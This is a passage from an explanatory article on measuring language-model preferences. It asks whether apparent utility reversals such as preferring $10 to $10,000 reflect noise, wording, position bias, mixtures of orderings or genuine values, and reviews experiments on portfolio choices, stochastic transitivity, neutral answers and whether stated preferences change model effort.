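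The main limitation for the question about $10 and $10,000 is that most ladders don't vary an amount. The researchers told Opus to vary quality or magnitude instead of the number of items. They gave going from a poor generator to an excellent one as an example of what to do, and going from one generator to five as an example of what to avoid. A richer description can introduce new features, much as the larger dinnerware set introduced broken saucers, whereas "You receive $10" and "You receive $10,000" differ only in the number.

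### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in all three GPT-5.4 models, by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model. With reasoning, Nano scored higher than the standard model did without it. Size had no consistent effect, since Mini scored higher than the standard model both with and without reasoning.

Enabling reasoning removed many of the inferred reversals, which would be surprising if most of them were stable features of the model's values. Reasoning lets the model work out what each outcome implies, so the large drop suggests that many of the reversals came from hasty or superficial readings.

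Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3 Super gained much less, rising from 76.0% to 80.1% and from 71.9% to 74.0%, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Direct accuracy fell in all three models. Nemotron answered every direct question correctly on 47 ladders without reasoning, but on only 20 with it.

Some of the improvement may also come from flatter curves. In all three GPT-5.4 models, fewer curves rose significantly when reasoning was on. A model that reaches the same verdict for all seven versions passes the strict test, even if it has stopped distinguishing between them. But reasoning also made held-out choices easier to predict, raising Nano's AUC by 8.9 points, so flatter curves probably don't explain all of the improvement.

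The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which told the model to take its time, so the effect of the reasoning setting can't be separated from the effect of the wording. In addition, the GPT models were limited to 150 or 200 output tokens (words or parts of words), while the other models that reasoned were allowed 3,000, so the gains can't be compared fairly between model families.

### Choosing between portfolios

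An economics experiment comes closer to varying plain amounts. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by two numbers, expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%.

In some questions, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, so any investor who likes returns and dislikes risk should choose it. The researchers used 680 such prompts for models with public weights, including versions with the options swapped, and up to 400 pairs for the other models.

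For the seven open-weight models, they read the scores for "A" and "B" directly, so there was no sampling noise. For the other five, they mostly estimated probabilities from repeated answers at a temperature of 1. They removed order effects by combining the two presentations:

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu′)

Δu is the log odds of choosing "A" over "B", and Δu′ is the same quantity after the portfolios swap places. A bias towards answering "A" adds the same amount to both, so subtracting Δu′ from Δu removes it. The preference between the portfolios remains after the subtraction because it changes sign when they swap.

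The monotonicity index is the share of pairs in which the better portfolio has the higher probability after this correction. It was 1.000 for all 12 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The two Qwen 3 models also scored 1.000 with two other wordings. For an open-weight model with no reversal in 340 pairs, the true reversal rate for pairs of this kind is unlikely to exceed 0.9%.

This is good evidence that direct reversals are rare when the options differ in clearly stated numbers. But it covers only one type of choice, and the index ignores how strongly a model prefers the better portfolio, so a 51% probability of choosing it counts as much as a 99% probability.

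The strength of the preferences was unstable. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, the odds of the model choosing one of the original two over the other often changed. On their scale, where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920, a change of about 17%. Fitted utilities depend on the strength of preferences as well as their direction, so a model could rank every obvious pair correctly while its choices still gave inconsistent information about how far apart the outcomes are.

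The study also shows how the choice of formula can produce a reversal. The researchers fitted the utility function V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the degree of risk aversion. With risk held constant, V rises until μ reaches 1/(2β) and then falls. For Ministral 3 8B, β is about 0.0114, so the turning point is a return of about 44%. Beyond the range of the experiment, the formula gives a return of 60% a lower utility than one of 40%, although none of the model's answers support this. When a formula can produce a reversal, researchers need to check whether it occurs within the range of amounts they tested.

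### Stated prices and exchanges

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) ran a test similar to the human pricing experiments on six models, using flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models judged what a described user would pay, not what the models themselves preferred. One such user cared mainly about keeping the fare low.

The models answered two types of question. One asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. If the user values each item at a fixed sum of money, the answers must be consistent.

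Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for a flight that costs $200 and $420 for one that costs $260. The first flight is worth $100 more to the user than its price and the second $160 more, so the second flight's price could rise by $60 before the user was indifferent between the two. The model should also answer $60 when asked directly how large that rise could be.

The experiment included 48 such comparisons, with 15 answers to each question. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement excludes zero, and the number in which the two methods each clearly favour a different offer.

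| Model | Methods disagree on the amount | Methods favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 of 48 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 of 48 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 of 48 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 of 48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 of 48 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 of 48 | 1 |

Sampling error cannot explain most of the disagreements about amounts, because more answers would measure them more precisely without removing them. Opposite choices are much rarer. If one method always detected the right offer, the other would clearly favour the wrong one by chance in at most 2.5% of comparisons, or about one in 48. The single cases for GPT-5.5 and Qwen could therefore be chance, but chance does not easily explain the six for Claude Opus 4.8.

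The size of the problem depended on the goods. Ford and colleagues assigned each item the value that best fitted all the answers, then measured the typical error that remained. This error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The comparison is rough because each domain had a different set of questions.

One of their additional tests varied the amount of a single feature, such as an apartment's floor area or a flight's duration. They asked for the payment that would compensate for the whole change, then divided the change into smaller steps and added up the payments for each step, which should give the same total. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the two totals was 8.3% of the price with two steps and 36.2% with 16. The gap was also larger with 16 steps than with two in the other five models. One possible reason is that models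 give round figures for small changes, so the rounding errors accumulate. The exact pattern is uncertain because they tested only four such changes.

These results weaken the claim that an inferred reversal is almost certainly estimation noise. When a model values two things separately, its answers can differ systematically from its direct comparison of them, as people's do. But most of the differences change the size of the gap rather than its direction, and they would reverse only a fairly small gap. The experiment also doesn't establish which method gives the better answer. An opposite choice here means that the two methods disagree, and in most cases neither offer is simply more of the other.

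### Plain sums of money and numbers of lives

No model in these experiments was asked to choose between $10 and $10,000. The ladder experiment drew on the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, which include both amounts among 17 sums from $1 to $100,000,000, each followed by the words "to use however you want". Ajayi and colleagues excluded all 17 because they differ only in quantity, but that would make them useful for testing whether a model prefers less money.

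The closest experiment on numbers of lives is in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. In three of its four sets of outcomes, models chose between numbers of lives saved, with the people or animals identified by nationality, religion or species. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 93.4% of held-out choices for nationalities, 93.7% for species and 98.6% for religions. These scores cover all kinds of pairs, so we can't tell from them whether a model ever chose to save fewer lives from the same group.

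A search found no published test that asks models to choose between two plain sums of money, or two numbers of lives, and reports how often they choose the smaller. The only direct evidence on sums of money is the critic's informal observation that the models picked the larger amount every time. A proper test would take only 1,360 questions, because the 17 excluded sums make 136 pairs and each pair would be asked about in both orders and five wordings. That is about a third of the number of direct questions that most of the models answered about the ladders.

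## Whether inconsistent choices are random or structured

A random utility model treats every inconsistent answer as noise around a single ordering of the outcomes. Noise could explain many of the falls in the ladder experiment. But a language model's answers might instead switch between two orderings, which would give the contradictions a pattern. The two explanations allow different combinations of choice probabilities, so researchers can test which one fits the data better.

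Counting cycles is not enough to tell whether inconsistent choices are random or structured. Mazeika and colleagues found a cycle rate of under 1% in the largest models of early 2025. That is far below the 25% that coin flips would produce, since two of the eight possible sets of answers about three outcomes form a cycle. But noise around a single ordering produces cycles too. Suppose a model chooses x over y 80% of the time, y over z 80% of the time, and x over z 90% of the time. If researchers ask about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle about 10% of the time. To look for structure, they have to compare the choice probabilities.

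### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Suppose a model chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, sets out three conditions on how often it should choose x over z:

- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two rates.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires more than 70%, the smaller of the two rates. (It also allows all three rates to be equal.)
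- Weak stochastic transitivity requires at least 50%. Below that, the model has a majority cycle, because most of its answers favour x over y, y over z, and z over x.

A Thurstonian model with the same variance for every outcome satisfies the strong condition. The utility gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z, so it is at least as large as either. With equal variances, a larger gap always means a higher choice probability.

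### Testing the strong condition

Chawla, Thompson and Young applied the strong condition to language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, published in September 2026. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers and asked which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, a dilemma from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings and both orders. Because each item was compared with every other item, an uneven selection of pairs cannot explain the results.

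The researchers ranked the items by their average win rate and looked at every set of three. If x ranks above y and y above z, the deficit is

max(P(x over y), P(y over z)) − P(x over z)

or zero if this is negative. For example, rates of 80%, 70% and 65% give a deficit of 15 percentage points. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triples.

Sampling error creates some deficit even when the strong condition holds. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that one item's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their average win rates, and never falls as that difference grows. They fitted a curve to the data under this assumption, without otherwise restricting its shape, and used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. If the real deficit is larger than almost all the simulated ones, noise around one ordering is a poor explanation for it.

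The pooled data failed this test in nearly all combinations of model and task. Pooling could cause a failure if different wordings produce different orderings, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. Their table covers 27 of the 28 model–task pairs, and every test in it is significant at the 5% level. The excess over the simulated average ranges from a negligible 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

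Keeping the order fixed does not remove a position bias, however. In each of these tests, the same member of a pair always came first. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 in units of the combined standard deviation, and the pull towards the first option is 0.8. If the better item always comes second, the model makes these choices:

| Pair | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|
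| x against y | Φ(0.5 − 0.8) = 38% |
| y against z | Φ(0.5 − 0.8) = 38% |
| x against z | Φ(1.0 − 0.8) = 58% |

Most answers favour z over y, y over x, and x over z. These majorities form a cycle even though the model has a single ordering and the same noise for every item.

The pooled data average over the two orders, which removes position bias. But they also combine the four wordings, so wording could explain the pooled result. Position bias could explain the other results. A test that used one wording and averaged over both orders would exclude both explanations. Chawla and colleagues describe a way of averaging the orders but report no results for it.

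### Noise that differs between outcomes

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and they name Thurstone's among them. This is too broad. As Makhijani and Ugander (2018) explain in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, the usual guarantee of stochastic transitivity requires noise that is both independent and identically distributed. The fits in *Utility Engineering* give each outcome its own variance, so they can violate the strong condition. For example:

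| Outcome | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.1 | 10 |
| y | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| z | 0 | 0.1 |

This model chooses x over y just over 50% of the time and y over z almost always, but x over z only 54% of the time. The strong condition requires that last rate to be nearly 100%, so it falls about 46 points short, even though the model has only one ordering of the means and everything else in it is independent noise.

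What such a model does have to satisfy is the moderate condition. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, prove this for a broad class of models that also allows the noise to be correlated. The reason is fairly simple. Let d be the gap between two means and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two random utilities. The choice probability is Φ(d/s), and s behaves like a distance, so s for x and z is at most the sum of s for x and y and s for y and z. Therefore

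d(x,z)/s(x,z) ≥ [d(x,y) + d(y,z)]/[s(x,y) + s(y,z)] ≥ the smaller of d(x,y)/s(x,y) and d(y,z)/s(y,z)

The last step holds because a ratio of two sums always lies between the separate ratios.

To contradict the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, researchers would need triples in which x beats z less often than x beats y and less often than y beats z. A majority cycle is the clearest case. Chawla and colleagues give one example from the Moral Machine, where GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They don't report how many of the 19,600 triples form such a cycle, or how many fail the moderate condition. (The "MST" column in their table shows a different measure, a cycle residual.) Their results are strong evidence against a single ordering with equal noise, but they don't show that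 the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* is wrong.

Singh and Davidov (2026) write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that when paired comparisons do not fit a single scale, the underlying preferences are likely, but not necessarily, intransitive.

Even a majority cycle would not rule out every random utility model. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their faces:

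- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3 on every face
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B two-thirds of the time, and so does B against C, C against D, and D against A. If each roll is an option's random utility, independent noise produces a cycle of preferences. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a cycle, even if the variances differ between options.

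### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers come from several orderings, each internally consistent. The idea is familiar from studies of groups. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The last figure would have to be at least 84% to meet the strong condition. But if 39% of the people rank fruit snacks first and most of the others rank them last, the group can produce these percentages even though each person is consistent.

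A mixture can also produce a majority cycle. Suppose a model follows each of three orderings a third of the time:

- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y

Suppose a model makes each choice by picking one of three orderings at random, with equal probability: x > y > z, y > z > x, or z > x > y. It will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, where each ordering corresponds to one voter's ranking.

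In the mixture model, each answer involves three random draws. The first selects an ordering k with probability πk. The second decides whether a fair coin flip will settle the question, which happens with probability αk. The third makes the choice, either by the coin flip or with a probability that depends on the utilities θ in that ordering, through the logistic function σ:

P(i over j) = Σ πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) σ(θik − θjk)]

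The researchers allowed up to five orderings and used a prior that favours fewer. They summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, where two orderings with equal weights count as 2 and two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The table shows their estimates, and a dagger marks those where the fitting procedure converged poorly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
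|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The highest estimates are the least certain, because in tests on simulated data the procedure recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Four of the estimates are above 4.

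In eight of the 28 cases, the procedure finds only one ordering, although the separate tests for each wording and order reject a single ordering with equal noise in all eight. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, for example, has an effective number of 1.00 but an excess deficit of 7.7 points, one of the largest. Something other than a mixture must explain the violations in these cases. It could be position bias, unequal noise, or some pairs being unusually hard to compare. Si gives an example that no mixture can produce, in which x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time, and x beats z only 60% of the time. In a mixture, the first two preferences would both hold in at least 80% of draws, so x would have to beat z at least 80% of the time.

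Multiple orderings do not have to reflect multiple values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering with the largest weight. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion, and it is hard to see it as a disagreement about values. On the Moral Machine, the orderings are sometimes easier to interpret as moral views. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering that protects children and pregnant women. The human answers contain a similar ordering with a weight of 59%, and another that protects people of high status with a weight of 26%.

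### Predicting held-out choices

A mixture has more free parameters than a single ordering, so it will fit the data at least as well even if the extra orderings mean nothing. To check for this, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four, and predicted the choices in the fifth. They compared the mixture with a single ordering in the logistic model, and with a single ordering that also allows coin flips. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as both, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

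On jokes and city populations, it gained little or nothing. The researchers estimate that five of the seven models have more than one effective ordering on jokes, and that OLMo has almost five on city populations. These estimates contradict their explanation that the models nearly follow one ordering on those tasks. In those cases, the extra orderings describe the answers without predicting new ones much better.

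The comparison also omits the most relevant alternative, a single-ordering model whose noise varies by item, like the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*. Both single-ordering models tested use equal noise for every item. A mixture might predict better simply because it can represent an item whose utility varies a lot, such as Denver. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated noise.

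The difference between random and structured inconsistency is partly a matter of description. A Thurstonian model draws a utility for every outcome, and each set of draws ranks the outcomes, so the model is itself a mixture of a great many orderings. A mixture of only a few distinct orderings is a more specific hypothesis, and majority cycles would be the best evidence for it.

### What a mixture implies for reversals

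If every ordering in a mixture ranks $10,000 above $10 and the weights are fixed, the model will choose $10,000 in a direct comparison. It will also choose $10,000 over any third outcome at least as often as it chooses $10 over that outcome. Suppose one ordering has a weight of 60% and the other 40%:

| | First ordering (60%) | Second ordering (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 beats a kayak | 90% | 50% | 74% |
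| $10 beats a kayak | 20% | 10% | 16% |

The larger sum does better in each column, so it does better on average, whatever the weights. Mixing orderings that all favour more money therefore cannot cause a direct reversal. It also cannot cause an inferred reversal when researchers compare both sums with the same outcomes and fit a model with equal variances.

If the two sums face different outcomes, an inferred reversal is still possible. Suppose a model follows each of these orderings a third of the time:

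- $10,000, $10, kayak, horse
- horse, $10,000, $10, kayak
- kayak, horse, $10,000, $10

All three rankings put $10,000 directly above $10. But the model chooses $10 over the kayak, the kayak over the horse, and the horse over $10,000, each two-thirds of the time. If researchers ask about only these three pairs, a logistic fit will rank $10 first and $10,000 last, and predict that the model chooses $10 over $10,000 in 89% of answers, although it never does. If they asked about all six pairs, the fit would rank $10,000 above $10.

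The weights may also depend on the question. Suppose a model has two orderings, and both rank $10,000 above $10. The first ranks both sums above the kayak, and the second ranks both below it. If the first ordering has a weight of 70% in questions that mention $10 but only 40% in questions that mention $10,000, the model will choose $10 over the kayak 70% of the time and $10,000 over the kayak 40% of the time. This is an inferred reversal in which both sums are compared with the same item. If asked to choose between the two sums directly, the model would still choose $10,000 every time, because both orderings rank it higher.

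A direct reversal requires at least one ordering that ranks $10 above $10,000. If that ordering has a weight of 10% in one wording and 60% in another, the model will choose the $10,000 in 90% of answers to the first and 40% of answers to the second. Researchers who used only the second wording would see a direct reversal, but if they averaged the two, they would find that the model chose the $10,000 in 65% of answers.

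Direct answers can also reveal whether the weights are shifting. With fixed weights, $10 can beat the kayak in a draw where $10,000 loses to it only if that draw ranks $10 above $10,000. Therefore

P($10 over kayak) − P($10,000 over kayak) ≤ P($10 over $10,000)

This holds for any outcome in place of the kayak and for any noise distribution. If a model chooses $10 over $10,000 in 1% of direct answers, it can choose $10 over any third outcome at most one percentage point more often than it chooses $10,000 over that outcome. A difference of 30 points, as in the example with the shifting weights, would show that the model's choices do not come from a fixed mixture of orderings, so no random utility model with fixed distributions can fit them.

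The ladder experiment has almost the right design for this test, but it ran at temperature 0. Repeating it at temperature 1 would show whether the falls are larger than a fixed mixture allows.

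## What a confirmed reversal would reveal about a model's values

Suppose a model chooses $10 over $10,000 whichever option is listed first, in every wording, and again in a second round of tests. Random errors and order effects no longer explain the choice. But the model might still prefer more money to less, because its choice reveals its values only if it understood the question as the researchers intended.

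There are at least six explanations. The table pairs each one with a change to the question and the answer we would then expect.

| Explanation | Change to the question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the numbers | State that one option pays $9,990 more | $10,000 |
| It reads each option as news about the world | Spell out what will not happen under each option | $10,000 |
| It is indifferent and has to pick something | Allow "no preference" as an answer | "No preference" |
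| It plays an assistant that should not want money or power | Give the money to someone else | $10,000 |
| It wants a moderate amount and no more | Offer $1 against $10 | $10 |
| It values having less for its own sake | Offer $1 against $10 | $1 |

Only the last two are non-monotonic values in the plain sense. A model that misreads the numbers or the question prefers more money once it understands the offer. An indifferent model has no preference. A model playing a selfless assistant doesn't treat its own money as a good, so monotonicity doesn't apply to it.

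Several explanations can be true at once. For example, if a model is nearly indifferent to money, even a faint aversion to seeming greedy is enough to make it choose the $10 every time. Researchers should therefore try the changes separately and then together.

### Misread numbers

A language model may receive "$10,000" as several separate tokens. The number is also ambiguous, because many countries use a comma as the decimal point, so "10,000" can mean ten. A model that read it that way would treat $10,000 as equal to $10, and a slight bias could determine which one it chose.

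If a reversal comes from misreading numerals, it should appear whatever the numbers count. A model that takes 10,000 for the smaller number should also choose 10 trees over 10,000 trees, and 10,000 deaths over 10 deaths. Writing the amount in words, as "ten thousand dollars", should remove the error. Asking separately which number is larger is a weaker test than stating the difference in the choice itself, because a model may compare two numbers correctly when asked and still fail to compare them when it chooses.

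The available evidence makes misreading an unlikely explanation for reversals between round sums. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or money, its choices shifted toward the money as the sum rose from $1,000 to $10,000. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, all 12 models favoured the option with the better numbers in every pair. Misreading is more plausible when the formats differ, as in "$1.2 million" against "$900,000", but neither experiment tested such pairs.

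### Options read as news

The critic argued that because the prompt in *Utility Engineering* describes the options as observations, a model may answer as if asked which piece of news it would rather hear. This differs from asking which outcome it would bring about, because news also changes what one believes about things it doesn't mention.

In the critic's example, doctors save someone from malaria. If this happens in Nigeria, where malaria is common, the rescue is simply good news. If it happens in the United States, where malaria is rare, there may also be an outbreak. Someone who values both lives equally could therefore reasonably prefer the Nigerian news, but a researcher who fitted utilities to their answers would wrongly report that they value Nigerian lives more.

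The same reasoning can produce a reversal within one country. Suppose doctors save 99 of every 100 malaria patients. News that they saved one American suggests that a traveller fell ill, while news that they saved 9,900 Americans suggests 10,000 infections and 100 deaths. Anyone who wants to avoid an epidemic should prefer the first piece of news, although it reports far fewer lives saved. This reversal would persist if the question were repeated, if the options were swapped, or if the wording changed but the question was still about news, and it would come from an ordinary wish that fewer people die.

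The critic tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini with a choice between saving a Muslim from terminal illness and receiving $30. When the rescue was listed first, the model chose the money with 68% probability. When the critic asked it to explain, the model wrote that the $30 was a tangible benefit and that the other option gave too little context about how saving the life would affect the world. The model did not suggest in its explanation that the person would die if it took the money.

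The critic then spelled out both consequences. One option was now $0 and the person's rescue, and the other was $30 and the person's death. The probability of choosing the money fell below 0.1%, whichever option was listed first.

The difference is smaller than 68% against 0.1% suggests, because with the original wording the model almost never chose the money when the $30 came first, so its average over the two orders was about 34%. Mazeika could not reproduce the 68%, and the critic's own results varied between attempts. The new wording also mentions a death, which could have changed the answer even if the model had understood the original choice. A better control would say "only the option you choose will happen" without mentioning a death.

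Mazeika defended the original wording as deliberate. His team wanted the model to evaluate the world implied by each observation, and did not intend the options to exclude each other. The team had added "who would otherwise die" in one version to check whether differences in healthcare between countries affected the answers, and he said the utilities hardly changed. He also thought the malaria example did not apply to his experiment, because people die of terminal illness everywhere.

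That reply deals with malaria but not with the general problem. Doctors cannot normally cure a terminal illness, so news that 10,000 patients survived one suggests a medical breakthrough, while a single survivor might just have been lucky. Here, reading the outcomes as news would exaggerate the value of larger numbers instead of reversing it. The critic is also right that if the utilities measure how good a piece of news is, they don't measure the value of a life on its own, which is what most readers would expect an exchange rate between lives to measure.

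For plain sums of money, the news explanation is less convincing. A payment of $10,000 might suggest an inheritance or compensation for an injury, but the link is weak. Researchers could remove the link by saying that both sums are prizes in the same draw.

### Indifference without a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether forced choices create rankings that the model would not otherwise express. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from the 11 countries Mazeika and colleagues had used. In one version, the model answered on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and in the other, they removed the midpoint. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders, three times, at a temperature of 1.

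GPT-4o chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons when it was available, and a ranking of countries appeared only when it was not. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers depend largely on how researchers ask for them.

Indifference alone doesn't explain the ranking, however. An indifferent model would pick at random or by position, so every country should score about the same after averaging over both directions. Something must have tipped the forced answers towards some countries. It could be a preference too weak to matter when the model can declare a tie, or a stronger one that the model doesn't express because it was trained to call all lives equal.

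A neutral answer is ambiguous, and how often models give one varies widely. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Depending on the model, these two answers made up 48.2% to 100% of responses. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", which isn't the same as indifference, because the model may have a clear preference in each particular case.

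The same study gives a reason to take a preference more seriously if the model still expresses it when it can answer neutrally. Mahajan and colleagues used a rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) to compare each model's ranking of the abstract values with its forced choices in detailed moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally about the abstract values and the researchers counted only its decisive answers. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained.

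If a model still picks $10 over $10,000 when it could answer "no preference", it probably isn't simply indifferent. Researchers could also add a small item, such as a coffee mug, to the $10,000. An indifferent model should then take the $10,000 and the mug. If the model being tested keeps choosing the $10, they can replace the mug with a kayak, then a car, until it switches. The value of the item that makes it switch shows how much the model will give up to have less money, which the "no preference" option cannot measure.

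### The role of an assistant

Companies train chat models to behave like helpful assistants. An assistant without a bank account has no use for money, and one that avoids acquiring power might object more to $10,000 than to $10. Such a model would pick the smaller sum when a forced-choice question doesn't let it decline both. If this explains the reversal, the model should also choose smaller amounts of other resources for itself, such as computing power or influence, but larger amounts for a charity or a user.

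*Utility Engineering* shows little sign of such a broad aversion. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Larger models increasingly disfavoured coercive power, which relies on force. For other kinds of power, the relationship was moderately positive, with no trend by model size. Anyone who attributes a reversal in money to the assistant role would have to explain why the role creates an aversion to money but not to these other kinds of power.

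It is also unclear how a model interprets "you". In a small informal test, the critic offered GPT-4o-mini years of healthy life for differently described recipients. The model valued them most for "you", less for "you" described as an AI assistant based on GPT-4, and least for an AI assistant based on GPT-4 without the word "you". If the model had interpreted "you" as an AI assistant, adding that description should have made little difference. A test of the assistant explanation should therefore specify the recipient, for example "you, an AI assistant" in one version and "a nurse in Leeds" in another.

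Another test is to change the model's role. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) instructed models to adopt different characters and measured which tasks they preferred. The preferences of an "evil" character correlated only weakly and negatively with those of the default assistant (−0.146). If a model prefers $10 over $10,000 as an assistant but $10,000 over $10 as a shopkeeper, its reversal belongs to the assistant role.

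A reversal specific to the assistant role would still matter, since most users encounter the model in that role. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences towards which all the characters leaned and found no clear evidence of one, which gives some reason to doubt that the role hides the model's real values. But it would be misleading to describe an assistant that declines money for itself as preferring less of a good.

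### A moderate amount, or as little as possible

People often want a moderate amount of something, such as food or sleep. Such preferences have a peak, and utility falls on both sides of it. Suppose a model likes $100 best and judges other sums by how many factors of ten separate them from $100:

U(N) = −(log₁₀ N − 2)²

Suppose a model's utilities are −4 for $1, −1 for $10, 0 for $100, −1 for $1,000 and −4 for $10,000. This model prefers $10 to $10,000, but also $10 to $1. A model that values having less for its own sake would also prefer $10 to $10,000, but it would prefer $1 to $10, and nothing at all to $1. Comparing only $10 and $10,000 cannot distinguish the two models, so researchers need to test the whole range of amounts.

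When the options are sums of money, researchers could test both explanations by letting the model return any part of the sum at no cost. A model that prefers to end up with $100 should then take the $10,000 and return $9,900, and one that prefers to end up with nothing could return it all. If the model still chooses the $10, its choice must reflect an aversion to something other than the amount it ends up with, such as accepting a large gift.

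Researchers would have to rule out the other five explanations to show that a model values having less of something for its own sake. No published experiment has done this for any model, and one that did would establish only how the model answers questions.

### Whether stated preferences affect conduct

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. The researchers fitted utilities for seven models, and the fits predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

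Each comparison used two versions of the same task, one promising an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better, without access to the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing the essays raised the win rate.

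The models could have written better texts. When the researchers added an appeal to try hard, the text won 76.8% of the time. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", it won 61.2% of the time. Some consequences mattered too, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no stated cause.

A model can therefore have a stable, predictable ranking of outcomes that makes no measurable difference to how well it writes. If the prospect of saving 1,000 lives doesn't improve an essay, there is little reason to expect a preference for $10 over $10,000 to affect one. But the experiment measures effort, and a preference could affect a model's decisions without changing its effort. A civil servant may write equally good reports for policies they like and dislike, and still vote for the ones they like. The models may also have doubted that the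 sponsor existed.

Evidence about decisions is more mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

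Mazeika considers this a test of action because what a language model says is effectively what it does. The critic objected that no painting was in danger and that the question read like a hypothetical. Both have a point. A written answer is an action when someone relies on it, as when a user asks whether to accept an offer. But the museum question mainly shows that the ranking carries over from answers given as letters to answers written in sentences. A more useful test of a reversal would be whether the model advises a user to take the $10, or picks the lower fee when it negotiates for itself.

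### Utilities inside the model

Mazeika's suggested check for swapped sums uses linear probes, which predict utilities from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In larger models, Mazeika and colleagues' probes predicted choices almost as well as the ordinary fit. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utility internally. They did not report how the probes ranked the sums of money.

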